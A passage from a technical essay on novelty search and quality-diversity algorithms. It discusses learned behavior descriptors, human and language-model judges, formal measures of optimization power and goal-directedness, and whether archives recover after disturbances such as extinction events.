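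2. It retrains the encoder on the sensor data it has collected, then recomputes the descriptors of all stored robots.

In AURORA, no one specifies that location or speed matters. The encoder can be an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it, or a simpler statistical method such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most.

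People still decide what the sensors record and in what units, and this can determine the result. Suppose a robot's data consist of its position, which varies between 0 and 10 meters, and the angle of its gripper, which varies between 0 and 1 radian. If principal component analysis reduces these to one number, it will keep mostly the position, because position varies more. If the programmer records the position in kilometers, it varies only between 0 and 0.01, and the descriptor becomes almost entirely the gripper angle. Rescaling all measurements to the same range would remove the effect of units, but it would also be a decision to treat every measurement as equally important.

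The behavior descriptor therefore depends largely on the encoder's training data rather than on the designer's choice. AURORA trains the encoder on data from the robots the search has found so far, and the encoder then influences which robots the search keeps. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) describes this as refining the encoding each time new solutions enter the archive.

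As a result, even the space to be covered is no longer fixed during the run. This undermines the argument that the QD-score never falls. Suppose two cells hold robots with fitness values of 750 and 400. After retraining, both robots may belong in the same cell, and if each cell has room for only one, the algorithm must discard the weaker robot. The total then falls from 1,150 to 750, even though neither robot's fitness has changed.

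*Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (Paolo, Coninx and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar approach for tasks that rarely give a reward, such as picking up an object. Its algorithm, STAX, trains an autoencoder during the run and searches for behaviors that are novel in the autoencoder's compressed version of the observations. It also favors observations that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, because a large error suggests that the autoencoder has been trained on few similar observations. When STAX finds a reward, it starts a separate local search to increase it.

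In three test environments, STAX performed about as well as existing methods while using much less prior information about the task. This suggests that such searches can succeed without a hand-made descriptor. STAX still has an objective, though, because its local searches explicitly maximize reward. Its exploration does not use reward and depends on what the autoencoder has learned to represent.

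It was not obvious beforehand that learned descriptors would be good enough. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) included AURORA in its comparisons to see how much performance a search might lose by learning its descriptor. But Paolo and colleagues cite one earlier study in which learned spaces produced more diverse solutions than hand-designed ones. *Gaining Insight into Quality Diversity* goes further and proposes freeing the search from having to define dimensions of diversity at all. It compares searches that use different measures of diversity, or none, by judging their results in several ways.

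### Tuning the descriptor to earlier successes

A program can also choose the descriptor by how well it helps to solve tasks. Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2016), in *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, did this with randomly generated mazes. They began with a general descriptor that lists how often a robot takes each action for each combination of sensor readings. They ran novelty search on a set of training mazes and recorded the first robot and the successful robot from each run that solved its maze. Then they gave the most weight to the features on which successful robots differed most from the initial ones:

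$$w_k = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \left|s_k - \bar{i}_k\right|^{\beta}$$

Here $S$ is the set of successful behaviors, $s_k$ is the value of feature $k$ for one of them, and $\bar{i}_k$ is the average value of that feature among the initial robots. $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favor large differences, and the tests used $\beta = 8$. Suppose initial robots drive forward 30% of the time in each of two situations, while successful robots do so 90% of the time in the first and 60% in the second. The differences are 0.6 and 0.3, so the first feature gets $2^8 = 256$ times as much weight as the second. A situation that no robot in the training data met gets no weight.

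The learned descriptor gave the highest success rate in all six groups of test mazes, most of which contained 5,000 mazes for each method. It beat final position, a record of the robot's actions, the unweighted version of the same descriptor, and selection for fitness. The advantage was largest in open mazes surrounded by trees, which gave robots endless new things to sense and diverted the other searches. When the training mazes were closed, no robot encountered a tree during training, so the learned descriptor took no account of trees.

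In this case an explicit outer objective shapes the descriptor. Meyerson and colleagues define the best descriptor as the one that makes success most likely on a maze drawn at random from the same group. Eight of the ten most heavily weighted features were actions that go against simply heading for the goal, which is how a robot escapes a deceptive dead end. So the descriptor contains a lot of information about what solutions look like.

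The learned descriptor still doesn't contain the solution to any particular test maze, since the training runs never included that maze and the weights don't describe its walls. The outer search has fixed a preference for varying the kinds of behavior that mattered in training. Meyerson and colleagues describe an earlier method that ties the descriptor more directly to the current task. It weights each feature by how much information that feature gives about fitness and updates the weights periodically during the run.

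The unweighted descriptor also did well, which counts against the view that novelty search owes its success to a cleverly fitted descriptor. Although nobody had designed it for reaching a location, it significantly outperformed final position in the mazes without trees. It lost this advantage in the mazes with trees.

### Letting a judge decide what is interesting

A person can also judge candidates directly, without writing a descriptor of what makes them interesting. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2013) let a user select promising robot behaviors from a set, then breed from them, start a short novelty search from them, or optimize them for fitness. On the deceptive mazes, this approach was three to four times better than novelty search alone and took about an eighth to a tenth of the wall-clock time,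 including the time the user spent choosing.

Woolley and Stanley say that neither the user nor the novelty search followed an explicit objective. But the experiment measured how quickly the maze was solved, and a user who knew this could recognize a robot that had started along the right route. The user's judgment may well have supplied information that distance to the goal does not provide. The novelty searches also relied on a descriptor to produce the behaviors the user chose from. Woolley and Stanley add that a user's standards are likely to change during the search, so the user's taste can guide it without fixing a target at the start.

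Later researchers have tried to capture this kind of judgment in a model. In Quality Diversity through Human Feedback (QDHF), Ding and colleagues (2023) ask people which of two items is more similar to a third, then train a model to place items so that the distances between them match the answers. The search uses the resulting space as its behavior space. The raters' sense of similarity determines the dimensions of this space, though nobody has to name them.

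Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback (QDAIF), by Bradley and colleagues (2023), uses a language model instead of human raters. The researcher describes the dimensions in ordinary language, such as the genre of a story or whether it ends happily. The language model writes new versions of stored texts, classifies each one along these dimensions and rates its quality. The researcher fixes the space as explicitly as in MAP-Elites, but the model's classifications and ratings determine what counts as a good romance or a tragic ending.

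OMNI, by Zhang and colleagues (2023), has no such list of dimensions. It selects tasks for a learning agent by combining a measure of how quickly the agent is improving with a language model's judgment of which tasks would be interestingly new, given what the agent can already do. Its successor OMNI-EPIC, by Faldor and colleagues (2024), also uses language models to write the tasks as code, and compares each new task with similar ones in an archive. In ShinkaEvolve, a 2025 system from Sakana AI that evolves computer programs, if a new program closely resembles a stored one, a language model can check whether the difference is meaningful before the program is tested.

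A language model that doesn't change during the run resembles the novelty score in applying one standard to a growing archive, apart from some randomness in its answers. But nobody has written this standard down. It comes from the model's training text and human feedback, and from the researcher's instructions. OMNI-EPIC's designer can't list in advance the tasks it will produce, but a model with a different standard would probably lead it to produce different ones.

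### A map with no destination marked on it

Defenders of novelty search can reply that choosing a behavior descriptor doesn't set a target. A person who chooses final position as the descriptor has decided that location matters, but not which location to reach or how to get there.

The search can also produce abilities that the descriptor doesn't specify. In *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*, Velez and Clune (2014) moved 50 robots that novelty search had evolved on the hard maze to another maze, more than twice as wide and long. They designed the new maze so that a robot repeating its old route would soon hit a wall. The transferred robots explored significantly more of it than robots with randomly generated networks. Novelty search also solved new tasks there significantly faster when it started from the transferred robots.

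Robots in the original maze had to avoid walls and pass through doorways to reach new places, although the descriptor rewarded neither. Velez and Clune used the goal to decide which robots to transfer, since each of the 50 was the first in its run to reach it. They found no significant difference between these robots and others that had learned the hard maze under a fitness function, although they needed 306 fitness-based runs to obtain 50 that solved it. The experiment shows that a simple descriptor can lead to skills it doesn't describe, but not that this is unique to novelty search.

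A designer's failure to predict the solution isn't enough to show that the descriptor doesn't fix the target. A target can be a condition that the result must satisfy, even if no one knows what will satisfy it. Someone who asks a program for the shortest route between two cities may be surprised by the route it finds, but the target was fixed from the start.

A better argument is that the descriptor usually doesn't favor the solution over other behaviors. This is true of final position, since the score treats the goal like any other spot. It is false of the yes-or-no descriptor and partly false of the walking robot's squared offsets, which give more weight to differences far from the start. The reply therefore holds for a single candidate only if the descriptor and the distance function treat the behaviors the user cares about roughly equally.

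The reply is much less convincing for the archive, because the target is the whole map. In MAP-Elites, the user's choice of descriptor, cells and fitness function determines which grids would be best, even though nobody knows which robots those grids would contain. In ordinary novelty search on a bounded space, the descriptor and the distance function likewise determine how well an archive covers the space. Only a descriptor that changes during the run, as in AURORA, leaves the standard for judging an archive open at the start.

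## How much optimization power do these searches have, measured in bits?

Once someone has chosen a ranking of outcomes, they can ask how likely chance alone would have been to do as well as the search did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, built a measure on this question in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It has two inputs. A preference ordering ranks the possible outcomes, and a default distribution gives the probability of each outcome if no optimization takes place. The optimization power of an outcome $x$ is then

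$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P_{\text{default}}(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

If eight outcomes are equally likely by default, the second best scores 2 bits, because the default probability of doing at least that well is 2 in 8. The best scores 3 bits and the worst 0. For a process whose results vary, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) averages the score over the outcomes the process produces.

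Lehman and Stanley's hard maze experiment allows a rough estimate. Random selection solved the maze in 4 of 40 runs. If we take that as the default and count only whether a run solves the maze, a solved run is worth $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, and a failed run is worth 0. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, so it averages 3.2 bits per run. Fitness-based search solved it in 3 of 40 and averages 0.25 bits, slightly less than random selection's 0.33. With only 40 runs of random selection, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%, so a solved run could be worth about 2 to 5 bits.

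The ranking in this example comes from someone who wants the maze solved, but novelty search does not use that ranking to choose parents. To measure how much novelty search optimizes by its own standard, we need a ranking that fits what it does.

### Does novelty search have "maxentropy preferences"?

Yudkowsky warns that optimization will be futile for anyone with "maxentropy preferences". In his example, a switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing the switch into the right position removes one bit of entropy from it, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that bit to go somewhere else, such as a photon of waste heat. This is worthwhile because nobody cares about the photon. Someone who cared about every photon as much as about the switch could never achieve a net gain.

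Yudkowsky uses the phrase to mean preferences that are themselves maximally disordered. Novelty search raises the entropy of behavior by spreading it out, but a preference for spread is very orderly. It takes one line to state, and it leaves out nearly everything about the robots, including their network weights and the routes they took. These omitted details play the same role as the photon. The scrambled score discussed earlier, which reshuffles its ranking with every new archive entry, is much closer to what Yudkowsky means.

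Yudkowsky also answers the objection that any process can be said to prefer exactly what it did. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, the result counts as 30 bits of optimization under a preference for that exact sequence. But stating the preference also takes 30 bits, so it doesn't shorten the description of the result. "Fill every cell of the grid", by contrast, is a short statement from which we can predict the state of thousands of cells.

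### An example with eight cells

Suppose the behavior space has eight cells. A random genome lands in cell 1 with probability 0.93 and in each of the other seven with probability 0.01. Suppose also that novelty search lands in all eight cells equally often in the long run, as Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx predict in *Novelty search*.

The entropy of a distribution over the cells is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{8} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

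The entropy of behavior is about 0.56 bits for random genomes and 3 bits, the maximum, for novelty search. Novelty search therefore makes behavior much less predictable, whereas optimization is usually thought to make it more predictable by concentrating outcomes in a small target.

How much optimization power this represents depends on what we rank. For a person who wants a robot in cell 8 and doesn't care about the other cells, a robot in cell 8 counts as $\log_2 100$, or about 6.64 bits, and any other robot counts as 0. Novelty search produces a robot in cell 8 one time in eight, so its expected power is about 0.83 bits, compared with 0.07 bits for random genomes and 6.64 bits for a search that always reaches cell 8.

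Now rank whole archives by how many cells they fill, and take eight random genomes as the default. They fill only about 1.5 cells on average. To fill all eight, one genome must land in cell 1 and each of the others in a different rare cell, and this can happen in 8! orders:

$$8! \times 0.93 \times 0.01^7 \approx 3.75 \times 10^{-10}$$

A full archive therefore represents about 31.3 bits of optimization. But if the default is to draw 1,000 random genomes and keep the first to land in each cell, a full archive represents almost zero bits. The chance of missing any particular rare cell is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so random draws fill the archive about 99.97% of the time.

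| What we rank | Preference | Default | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single candidate | Cell 8 | 1 random genome | 0.83 bits on average |
| Single candidate | Any cell except cell 1 | 1 random genome | 3.36 bits on average |
| Archive | All eight cells filled | 8 random genomes | 31.3 bits |
| Archive | All eight cells filled | 100 random genomes | 4.7 bits |
| Archive | All eight cells filled | 1,000 random genomes | 0.0004 bits |

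So the same search can have large or negligible optimization power, depending on whether we rank candidates or archives and what we compare them with. If eight robots each land at random in one of eight equally likely cells, they fill about 5.25 cells on average and all eight only 0.24% of the time. A population can therefore match the predicted end state perfectly and still leave some cells empty. An archive that never deletes an entry will eventually fill every cell.

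Filling the last few cells accounts for much of the total. Compared with eight random genomes, an archive with at least four filled cells scores 6.7 bits, one with at least seven scores 22.9 bits, and filling the eighth adds another 8.4 bits. Bowman and Grindrod saw a similar effect when they built an archive of 16-bit strings that all differed from each other in at least four places. Their archive reached 478 strings, and the last few were the hardest to find. They suggest switching to an exhaustive search of the remaining strings at that stage.

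### Choosing the default distribution

Comparing a full archive with eight random genomes is fair only if novelty search evaluated eight candidates too. A real search would need many more, because it can't predict which mutation will reach an empty cell. If it used 100 evaluations, the right figure is 4.7 bits, and if it used 1,000, random sampling would have done as well. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't include the number of trials, and one early reader objected that this leaves out a common way of judging how well an optimization process works.

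*Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) measures the probability that a search procedure finds a good enough solution within a fixed budget, so very different procedures can be compared on a common scale. When nobody knows the best possible solution, the paper uses the best one found by a search with a large budget as a reference.

*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) explains why bits can be more informative than success rates. A component that raises the probability of success from $2^{-100}$ to $2^{-10}$ gains 90 bits, but looks useless on a plot of success rates because both are close to zero. The paper also says that comparisons across tasks must report the distribution, the budget, the unit and the standard for judging results. The eight-cell table shows why the budget, for example, is needed, since we can learn little about the search from "31.3 bits"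 without it.

Once the budget is fixed, the measurement still depends on which random process serves as the baseline. The simplest baseline draws every genome independently. Another, used as a control by Doncieux and colleagues, keeps the whole evolutionary algorithm but chooses parents at random. Its lineages can drift into regions that independent genomes hardly ever reach. A comparison with independent draws therefore credits novelty search with everything that evolution by mutation contributes, while a comparison with random selection isolates the effect of how it chooses parents. *OPT-BENCH* (2026), a test of how well language-model agents improve their own solutions, uses independent draws as its lower bound, with the same agent producing each solution without memory of earlier attempts. This baseline already includes all the skill the model has from training, so the comparison isolates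 what the agent gains from feedback.

At least one experiment suggests that novelty search can beat independent draws. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) studied networks that process signals through fixed internal connections, using three measured properties as the behavior space. With the same number of evaluations, novelty search reached further than random sampling in every dimension, at every network size tested. Random sampling also covered the space less evenly as the networks grew. This supports a positive score for the archive as a whole, but we can't convert the result into bits without knowing how often random sampling would have covered as much. In Mouret and Clune's experiment, random sampling covered more cells than novelty search with local competition, so the score isn't always positive.

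Some readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected to using a default. If a room would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without a cleaning robot, a tidy room is worth 11 bits. The critics found it odd that a fact about the robot should depend on someone's beliefs about a room without it, and one of them argued that finding the right default is basically the whole problem. The defense was that a controlled experiment can replace those beliefs. We could set up the same messy room twice and put the robot in only one of them. This is easy for an evolutionary search, because a programmer can rerun it with random selection and count the results. We still have to choose between random genomes and random selection as the control, and that choice depends on which part of the search we want to assess.

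### The least change that does as well

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of outcomes. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, proposed one that uses a utility function, which also says how much better one outcome is than another. His proposal starts from how much a process changes the default distribution, whether or not the change is an improvement. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is a standard way to quantify the difference between two distributions $p$ and $q$:

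$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Let $p$ be the default, $a$ the distribution that the process achieves, and $u$ the utility function. If the process does at least as well as the default, its optimization is the smallest change that would have done as well:

$$\mathrm{OP}(p, a, u) = \min_{q:\ \mathbb{E}_q[u]\, \ge\, \mathbb{E}_a[u]} D(p \,\|\, q)$$

If the process lowers expected utility, it gets a negative score, based on the smallest change that would restore expected utility to its default level.

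In the eight-cell example, the divergence from the default to the uniform distribution is about 2.44 bits, which equals the rise in entropy from 0.56 to 3 bits. But a person who only wants cell 8 can't credit novelty search with all of it. The smallest change that reaches cell 8 one time in eight raises its probability to 0.125 and shrinks all the others in proportion, which takes only 0.14 bits. The other 2.30 bits come from spreading robots over cells the person doesn't care about. For someone who wants robots in cell 1, novelty search scores −2.83 bits, because it made cell 1 much less likely.

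A preference for spread doesn't score the full 2.44 bits on Garrabrant's measure, because the measure compares distributions by expected utility, and no utility function over single cells can favor spread. The expected utility of the uniform distribution is the average of the eight cells' utilities. At least one cell must be as good as this average, so always landing in that cell is at least as good as spreading out. If we ranked distributions by entropy instead, no other distribution would do as well as the uniform one, and the smallest change would be 2.44 bits, but that would be a new measure with a different kind of preference.

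The difficulty disappears if the outcomes are archives. The number of filled cells is an ordinary utility function over archives, and so is a function that gives 1 to a full archive and 0 to any other. Under the second function, a search that fills its archive 99% of the time scores about 6.6 bits on Garrabrant's measure and 31 on Yudkowsky's, against a default of eight random genomes. The scores differ because Garrabrant's measure is a divergence that weights each outcome by its default probability. Full archives have almost no probability under this default, so the score on Garrabrant's measure depends mainly on how far the search reduces the chance of failure, here from almost 1 to 0.01. A search that never failed would score infinitely many bits on this measure. Against a default of 1,000 random genomes, which fill the archive more than 99% of the time, the search that succeeds 99% of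 the time scores slightly below zero.

### Requirements that lead back to expected utility

Garrabrant's proposal was a response to a negative result. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had asked whether there could be a theory of optimization as tidy as Shannon's theory of information, and listed six formal requirements for a measure based on a utility function:

- Small changes in the distributions or the utility function never make the score jump.
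- Multiplying the utility function by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding a constant to the utility function leaves the score unchanged.
- The score is zero if expected utility is the same as under the default.
- Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- If a process follows one plan with some probability and another plan otherwise, its score is the average of the two plans' scores, weighted by those probabilities.

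They also wanted the measure to be interesting and not weird, which they left informal. They proved that any measure with the six formal properties must have the form

$$\mathrm{OP}(p, a, u) = c \,\big(\mathbb{E}_a[u] - \mathbb{E}_p[u]\big)$$

where $c$ is a positive scaling factor that may depend on the default and the utility function. The averaging requirement means that each outcome has its own score, and the score of a distribution is the average over its outcomes. Since these averages must rank distributions exactly as expected utility does, the scores can differ from the utilities only in their unit and zero point. The requirement about unchanged utility then fixes the zero point at the default. Only the unit remains open. A clever choice of unit might still be informative, but MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel took the result as fairly strong evidence that no interesting measure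 has all six properties.

For archives ranked by the number of filled cells, such a measure is the archive's coverage minus the default's coverage. In the eight-cell example, a full archive covers about 6.5 more cells than eight random genomes do, but almost no more cells than 1,000 random genomes do. Researchers can already report both numbers without a theory of optimization power.

Each measure in bits fails at least one requirement on the list. Garrabrant's meets five but fails the averaging requirement. Yudkowsky's meets the averaging requirement, but a process with higher expected utility can get a lower score. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A process that always achieves the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. Another that achieves the best outcome half the time and the worst otherwise has an expected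 utility of only 2, but scores 0.79 bits. This matters less for someone who has only a ranking of outcomes, since they have no utilities to average.

### Rare outcomes without a ranking

A more recent measure needs only a division of outcomes into valid and invalid, which seems to suit novelty search better. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, proposes to measure intelligence by how much a system raises the probability of outcomes that are rare but valid. Validity depends on the domain. For a physical system it might mean being physically possible, and for a text, being coherent. Without this condition, random noise would score well, because it produces improbable outcomes all the time. If a set $V$ of rare, valid outcomes has probability $\delta$ under a passive baseline and probability $P(V)$ under the system, the score, called the lift, is

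$$\frac{P(V) - \delta}{\delta}$$

In the eight-cell example, suppose cells 2 to 8 are the rare, valid outcomes. Novelty search raises their combined probability from 0.07 to 0.875, a lift of 11.5. The lift is the same if only cell 8 is valid, or if any other selection of rare cells is, because novelty search makes every rare cell 12.5 times as likely. We can therefore state the lift without deciding which rare cell we want to reach.

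However, a search doesn't get a higher lift for spreading across more cells. With cells 2 to 8 valid, a search that always lands in cell 8 has a lift of 13.3, higher than that of the search that visits all eight cells, because it never returns to cell 1. To count diversity as an achievement, we would again have to treat whole archives as the outcomes.

Chattopadhyay also argues that to achieve a large lift, a system must simulate the world, including itself, accurately enough to identify the rare futures worth aiming for. The proof assumes that the system never raises the probability of valid futures that its simulation didn't identify. Novelty search breaks this assumption because it has no model of the maze, yet it makes unvisited corridors more likely to be reached by breeding from unusual robots. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that novelty search needs such a simulation.

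### Scoring a search whose objective changes

All these measures judge results by a standard that stays the same. One can also ask how well an objective predicts a system's choices, and this works even if the objective changes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define maximum-entropy goal-directedness in this way. They compute it in three steps:

1. For each level of expected utility that a decision-maker could achieve, find the most random way of choosing that achieves it.
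2. Pick whichever of these models best predicts the system's actual choices.
3. Subtract the predictive accuracy of a model in which all choices are equally likely.

Suppose cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and it beats coin-flipping by about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and so does one that always moves away, because the measure counts reliable failure as equally goal-directed.

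The score depends on what counts as a decision. If the search in the eight-cell example chooses genomes, then random genomes score 0 and the uniform end state scores 2.83 bits, assuming all genomes within a cell are equally likely. The utility function that best explains the end state ranks cells 2 to 8 above cell 1. If the cell itself counted as the decision, the uniform end state would score 0 and random genomes would score 2.44 bits, which would count as optimization toward cell 1. Treating the genome as the decision is more sensible, because a search can pick genomes directly but not cells.

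When the objective changes during a search, the score depends on which variables the utility function may use. MacDermott and colleagues note that when an agent receives its goal as an instruction, we can fully recognize its goal-directedness only if the utility function can depend on that instruction. The archive plays a similar role in novelty search. In the earlier example, the search chose 4 over −2, stored 4 in the archive, and then chose −2 over 4. A utility function of behavior alone predicts these two choices no better than chance and scores 0 bits, while one that also depends on the archive predicts both perfectly and scores 2 bits.

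However, as with the coin-flipping program discussed earlier, some function of behavior and archive will fit almost any run, so it is too easy to get a high score if we choose the utility function afterwards. MacDermott and colleagues describe the same problem for functions of a system's own actions. We can avoid it by using the novelty score as the utility function.

Doncieux and colleagues used a procedure for the hard maze that keeps the 100 most novel of 300 robots in each generation. There are about $2^{271}$ ways to choose 100 robots from 300. If there are no ties, the program always makes the one choice with the highest total novelty, so it scores about 271 bits per generation. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same figure if random selection is the default, and Garrabrant's gives infinity because the program never makes any other choice. Chattopadhyay's lift has no natural value here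 unless we decide what is valid. If only empty cells are valid, the valid set shrinks as the archive grows, and lift can't be measured once every cell is full.

But the figure of 271 bits per generation measures only how strictly the program applies its rule. A program that kept the 100 least novel robots would get the same goal-directedness score, and so would one that used the scrambled score. We also can't add up the bits from 1,000 generations to measure what the search achieved, since each generation's bits refer to a different ranking. To find out whether the selection accomplished anything, we have to compare the final archive, or the share of runs that solved the maze, with a control.

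The fit between a goal and a system's choices can also mislead. MacDermott and colleagues trained agents to cross a small grid to a goal region, which they enlarged in stages. As the region grew, the agents' measured goal-directedness towards the stated goal fell, because reaching a large region is weaker evidence of aiming for it. When the researchers let the utility function vary, the score stayed high, because the agents always went to the nearest goal squares and so appeared to be aiming for those squares in particular.

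Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that behavior often isn't enough to distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it, such as whether a mouse's goal is to eat cheese or to eat this particular piece of cheese. They conclude that such scores show how well a formal model fits a system, and don't measure an objective property of the system. Novelty search is an easier case than a mouse because we can read its selection rule in the code instead of inferring it from behavior. But the same problem arises when we ask what the whole run optimizes, because the code doesn't specify whether to score its archive by the number of filled cells, the covering radius or the evenness of the spread.

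## Do these searches return to the same end state when disturbed?

Every score in bits depends on a default distribution. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines optimization without one, by asking what a system does when someone interferes with it. An optimizing system, on this definition, meets three conditions:

- There is a set of starting states, the basin of attraction, from which the system tends towards a target set of states.
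- The target set is smaller than the basin.
- The system still tends towards the same target set if something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess $x$ and keeps moving it downhill on the function $(x^2 - 2)^2$, which is lowest where $x^2 = 2$. Suppose that each step is 0.01 times the slope, and that someone overwrites a nearly finished estimate with 3. The next estimates are about 2.16, 1.93 and 1.80, and the program ends at 1.414, as it would have without the change. Only some values lead to 1.414, though, and these make up its basin. If someone writes in −3, which is outside the basin, the program ends at −1.414 instead.

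Billiard balls rolling on a table also come to rest, but if someone moves one while they are rolling, they stop in a different arrangement. They don't tend toward any small set of arrangements, so the table is not an optimizing system.

A review of the essay points out that the third condition adds nothing to the first. A disturbance only puts the system in another state, and if that state is still in the basin, the system will move toward the target from there. Likewise, deleting a few entries from an archive leaves the search in a state from which it could have started.

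### Lineages wander, but archives can end up the same

In the earlier example, behaviors lie between −2 and 4, $k = 1$, and the archive holds 0 and 1. An ideal novelty search visits 4 and then −2. If someone forces it to visit −2 first, 4 still has the highest novelty score, so the search goes there next.

| | First visit | Second visit | Archive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 4 | −2 | −2, 0, 1, 4 |
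| Disturbed | −2 | 4 | −2, 0, 1, 4 |

The latest candidate ends up somewhere else, like a billiard ball, but the archive is the same.

Doncieux and colleagues found that the population in a real novelty search keeps moving, so a lineage has no end state to return to. A lineage selected for fitness would presumably tend to return toward the goal if it were disturbed.

If the behavior space has a finite number of cells, the archive has an end state. Eight cells can be filled or empty in $2^8 = 256$ ways, and only one of these has every cell filled. If mutation can eventually reach every cell and the search never deletes an entry, it can stop only when every cell is filled. If someone deletes three entries, the search will fill those cells again. The target is therefore a single pattern, even though that pattern covers the whole behavior space. Without cells, the target can be a set of many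 archives, such as the ε-nets discussed earlier, and the search may end at a different one after a deletion.

*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) describes optimization as a reduction in entropy, in which a process concentrates many possible starting states into a few final ones. In the eight-cell example, novelty search lowers the entropy of the archive but raises the entropy of a single robot's behavior, from 0.56 to 3 bits. If all 256 archive patterns are equally likely at the start, the archive's entropy is 8 bits, and it falls to 0 once the archive is certain to be full.

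MAP-Elites also refills its cells, unless the whole grid is emptied. It draws every parent from the grid, so it would then have to start again with random genomes. Recovery can also be slow, because the search chooses parents without regard to where the gaps are. Suppose one cell of a full 2,500-cell grid is emptied, and only the four cells next to it can produce a robot that lands there, each in one out of eight attempts. The search picks one of these four about once in 625 draws, so it needs about 5,000 evaluations on average to fill the gap.

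Neither search recovers from every kind of disturbance. In the earlier maze grid, no robot can have a fitness above 1,000, so if someone writes a fitness of 2,000 into a cell, no offspring can ever replace the occupant. A false entry in a novelty search archive does similar damage because it lowers the score of any robot that stops at the location it records. Flint treats robustness as a matter of degree, measured by how many kinds of disturbance a system can recover from and how large they can be. The square root program, for example, recovers only from changes to its current estimate.

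### Random sampling passes the same test

A program can refill an archive without selecting for novelty. Suppose it draws random genomes and keeps the first to land in each of the eight cells. With the probabilities used earlier, 0.93 for cell 1 and 0.01 for each of the others, it fills the archive after about 259 draws on average. If someone then empties some of the cells, it will refill them.

One of Flint's readers imagined a bottle with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. Molecules bounce around the room until they hit the cap, and eventually they are all in the bottle. The reader argued that this is an optimizing system, although a bottle with an ordinary cap is not. An archive that never deletes an entry works like the one-way cap. *Defining optimization*, by the agent-theory research group Dovetail, accepts that even very simple systems with attractors are optimizers and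 treats agents as the more interesting class. That position is consistent, but it means the deletion test can't distinguish novelty search from random sampling. To tell them apart, we have to compare how quickly they fill the archive.

The size of the target also depends on how we count archives. If 1,000 different genomes land in each of the eight cells, and each cell stores one of them or none, there are $1001^8$ possible archives, of which $1000^8$, or 99.2%, are full. The target set is then almost as large as the basin, so filling the archive hardly counts as optimization. Another reader raised a more general version of this problem. Anyone can make a program look like a powerful optimizer by adding dummy variables that it always resets to zero, because this enlarges the basin and leaves the target unchanged.

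MAP-Elites has a small target whether we count patterns or genomes. If each cell has a single best genome, only one of the roughly $10^{24}$ possible archives holds the best genome in every cell. But a search may fill its grid with robots that perform poorly long before it reaches that archive, as three of the runs by Pugh, Soros and Stanley did.

### Extinction events

Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015), in *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution*, ran an experiment close to the deletion test. They evolved maze robots and two-legged walkers with NEAT and divided the ground into squares, 20 by 20 for the maze and 40 by 40 for the walkers. Each square could hold a limited number of the robots that finished there, and the program discarded the rest. Extinction events removed all robots except those in five randomly chosen squares, either every 300, 600 or 900 generations or at random intervals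 between 300 and 900. They ran each version, including a control without extinctions, 60 times for 5,000 generations.

After each extinction, the survivors' descendants spread over the grid again, and they did so faster as the run went on. Lehman and Miikkulainen counted how many additional squares the robots occupied ten generations after each extinction. This number tended to be larger for later extinctions, with a rank correlation above 0.5 for every combination of task and schedule. With an extinction every 600 generations, the maze robots eventually occupied more squares than in the control.

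Lehman and Miikkulainen explain this by evolvability. A lineage whose mutations produce varied behavior spreads over more squares, so it is more likely to have members in the five that survive. They estimated a robot's evolvability by creating 200 mutants of it and counting the squares where the mutants finished. Evolvability was significantly higher with extinctions than without.

They found the same effect in a model without robots. Each organism had a position on a 401-by-401 grid and an inherited probability that its offspring would move to a neighboring square. Without extinctions, this probability stopped rising on average after about 2,000 generations, when organisms had filled the grid. It kept rising when there were extinctions, and rose higher when they were more frequent.

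So these searches tend back towards a full grid, but fill it with different robots. This fits Flint's definition, since the target can be a set of many states. For example, a tree that loses a branch will grow into a different shape, but still grows towards its full size. The searches would fail the test if we defined the target as a particular collection of genomes.

In these experiments the squares held the living population, and the program did not use novelty scores. A companion paper, *Enhancing Divergent Search through Extinction Events* (Lehman and Miikkulainen, 2015), finds that extinctions increase evolvability in searches driven towards diversity but not in searches driven towards an optimum. According to its *Supplemental Figures*, extinctions in the maze increased evolvability under novelty search and decreased it under a search for a fixed objective. A grid-based search also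 repopulated the maze increasingly quickly after extinctions that spared only ten squares, until few squares were left to discover.

Evolvability recovered after Doncieux and colleagues restarted novelty search with random robots. The search returned to a kind of population rather than to a particular pattern in the archive.

### Archives that forget

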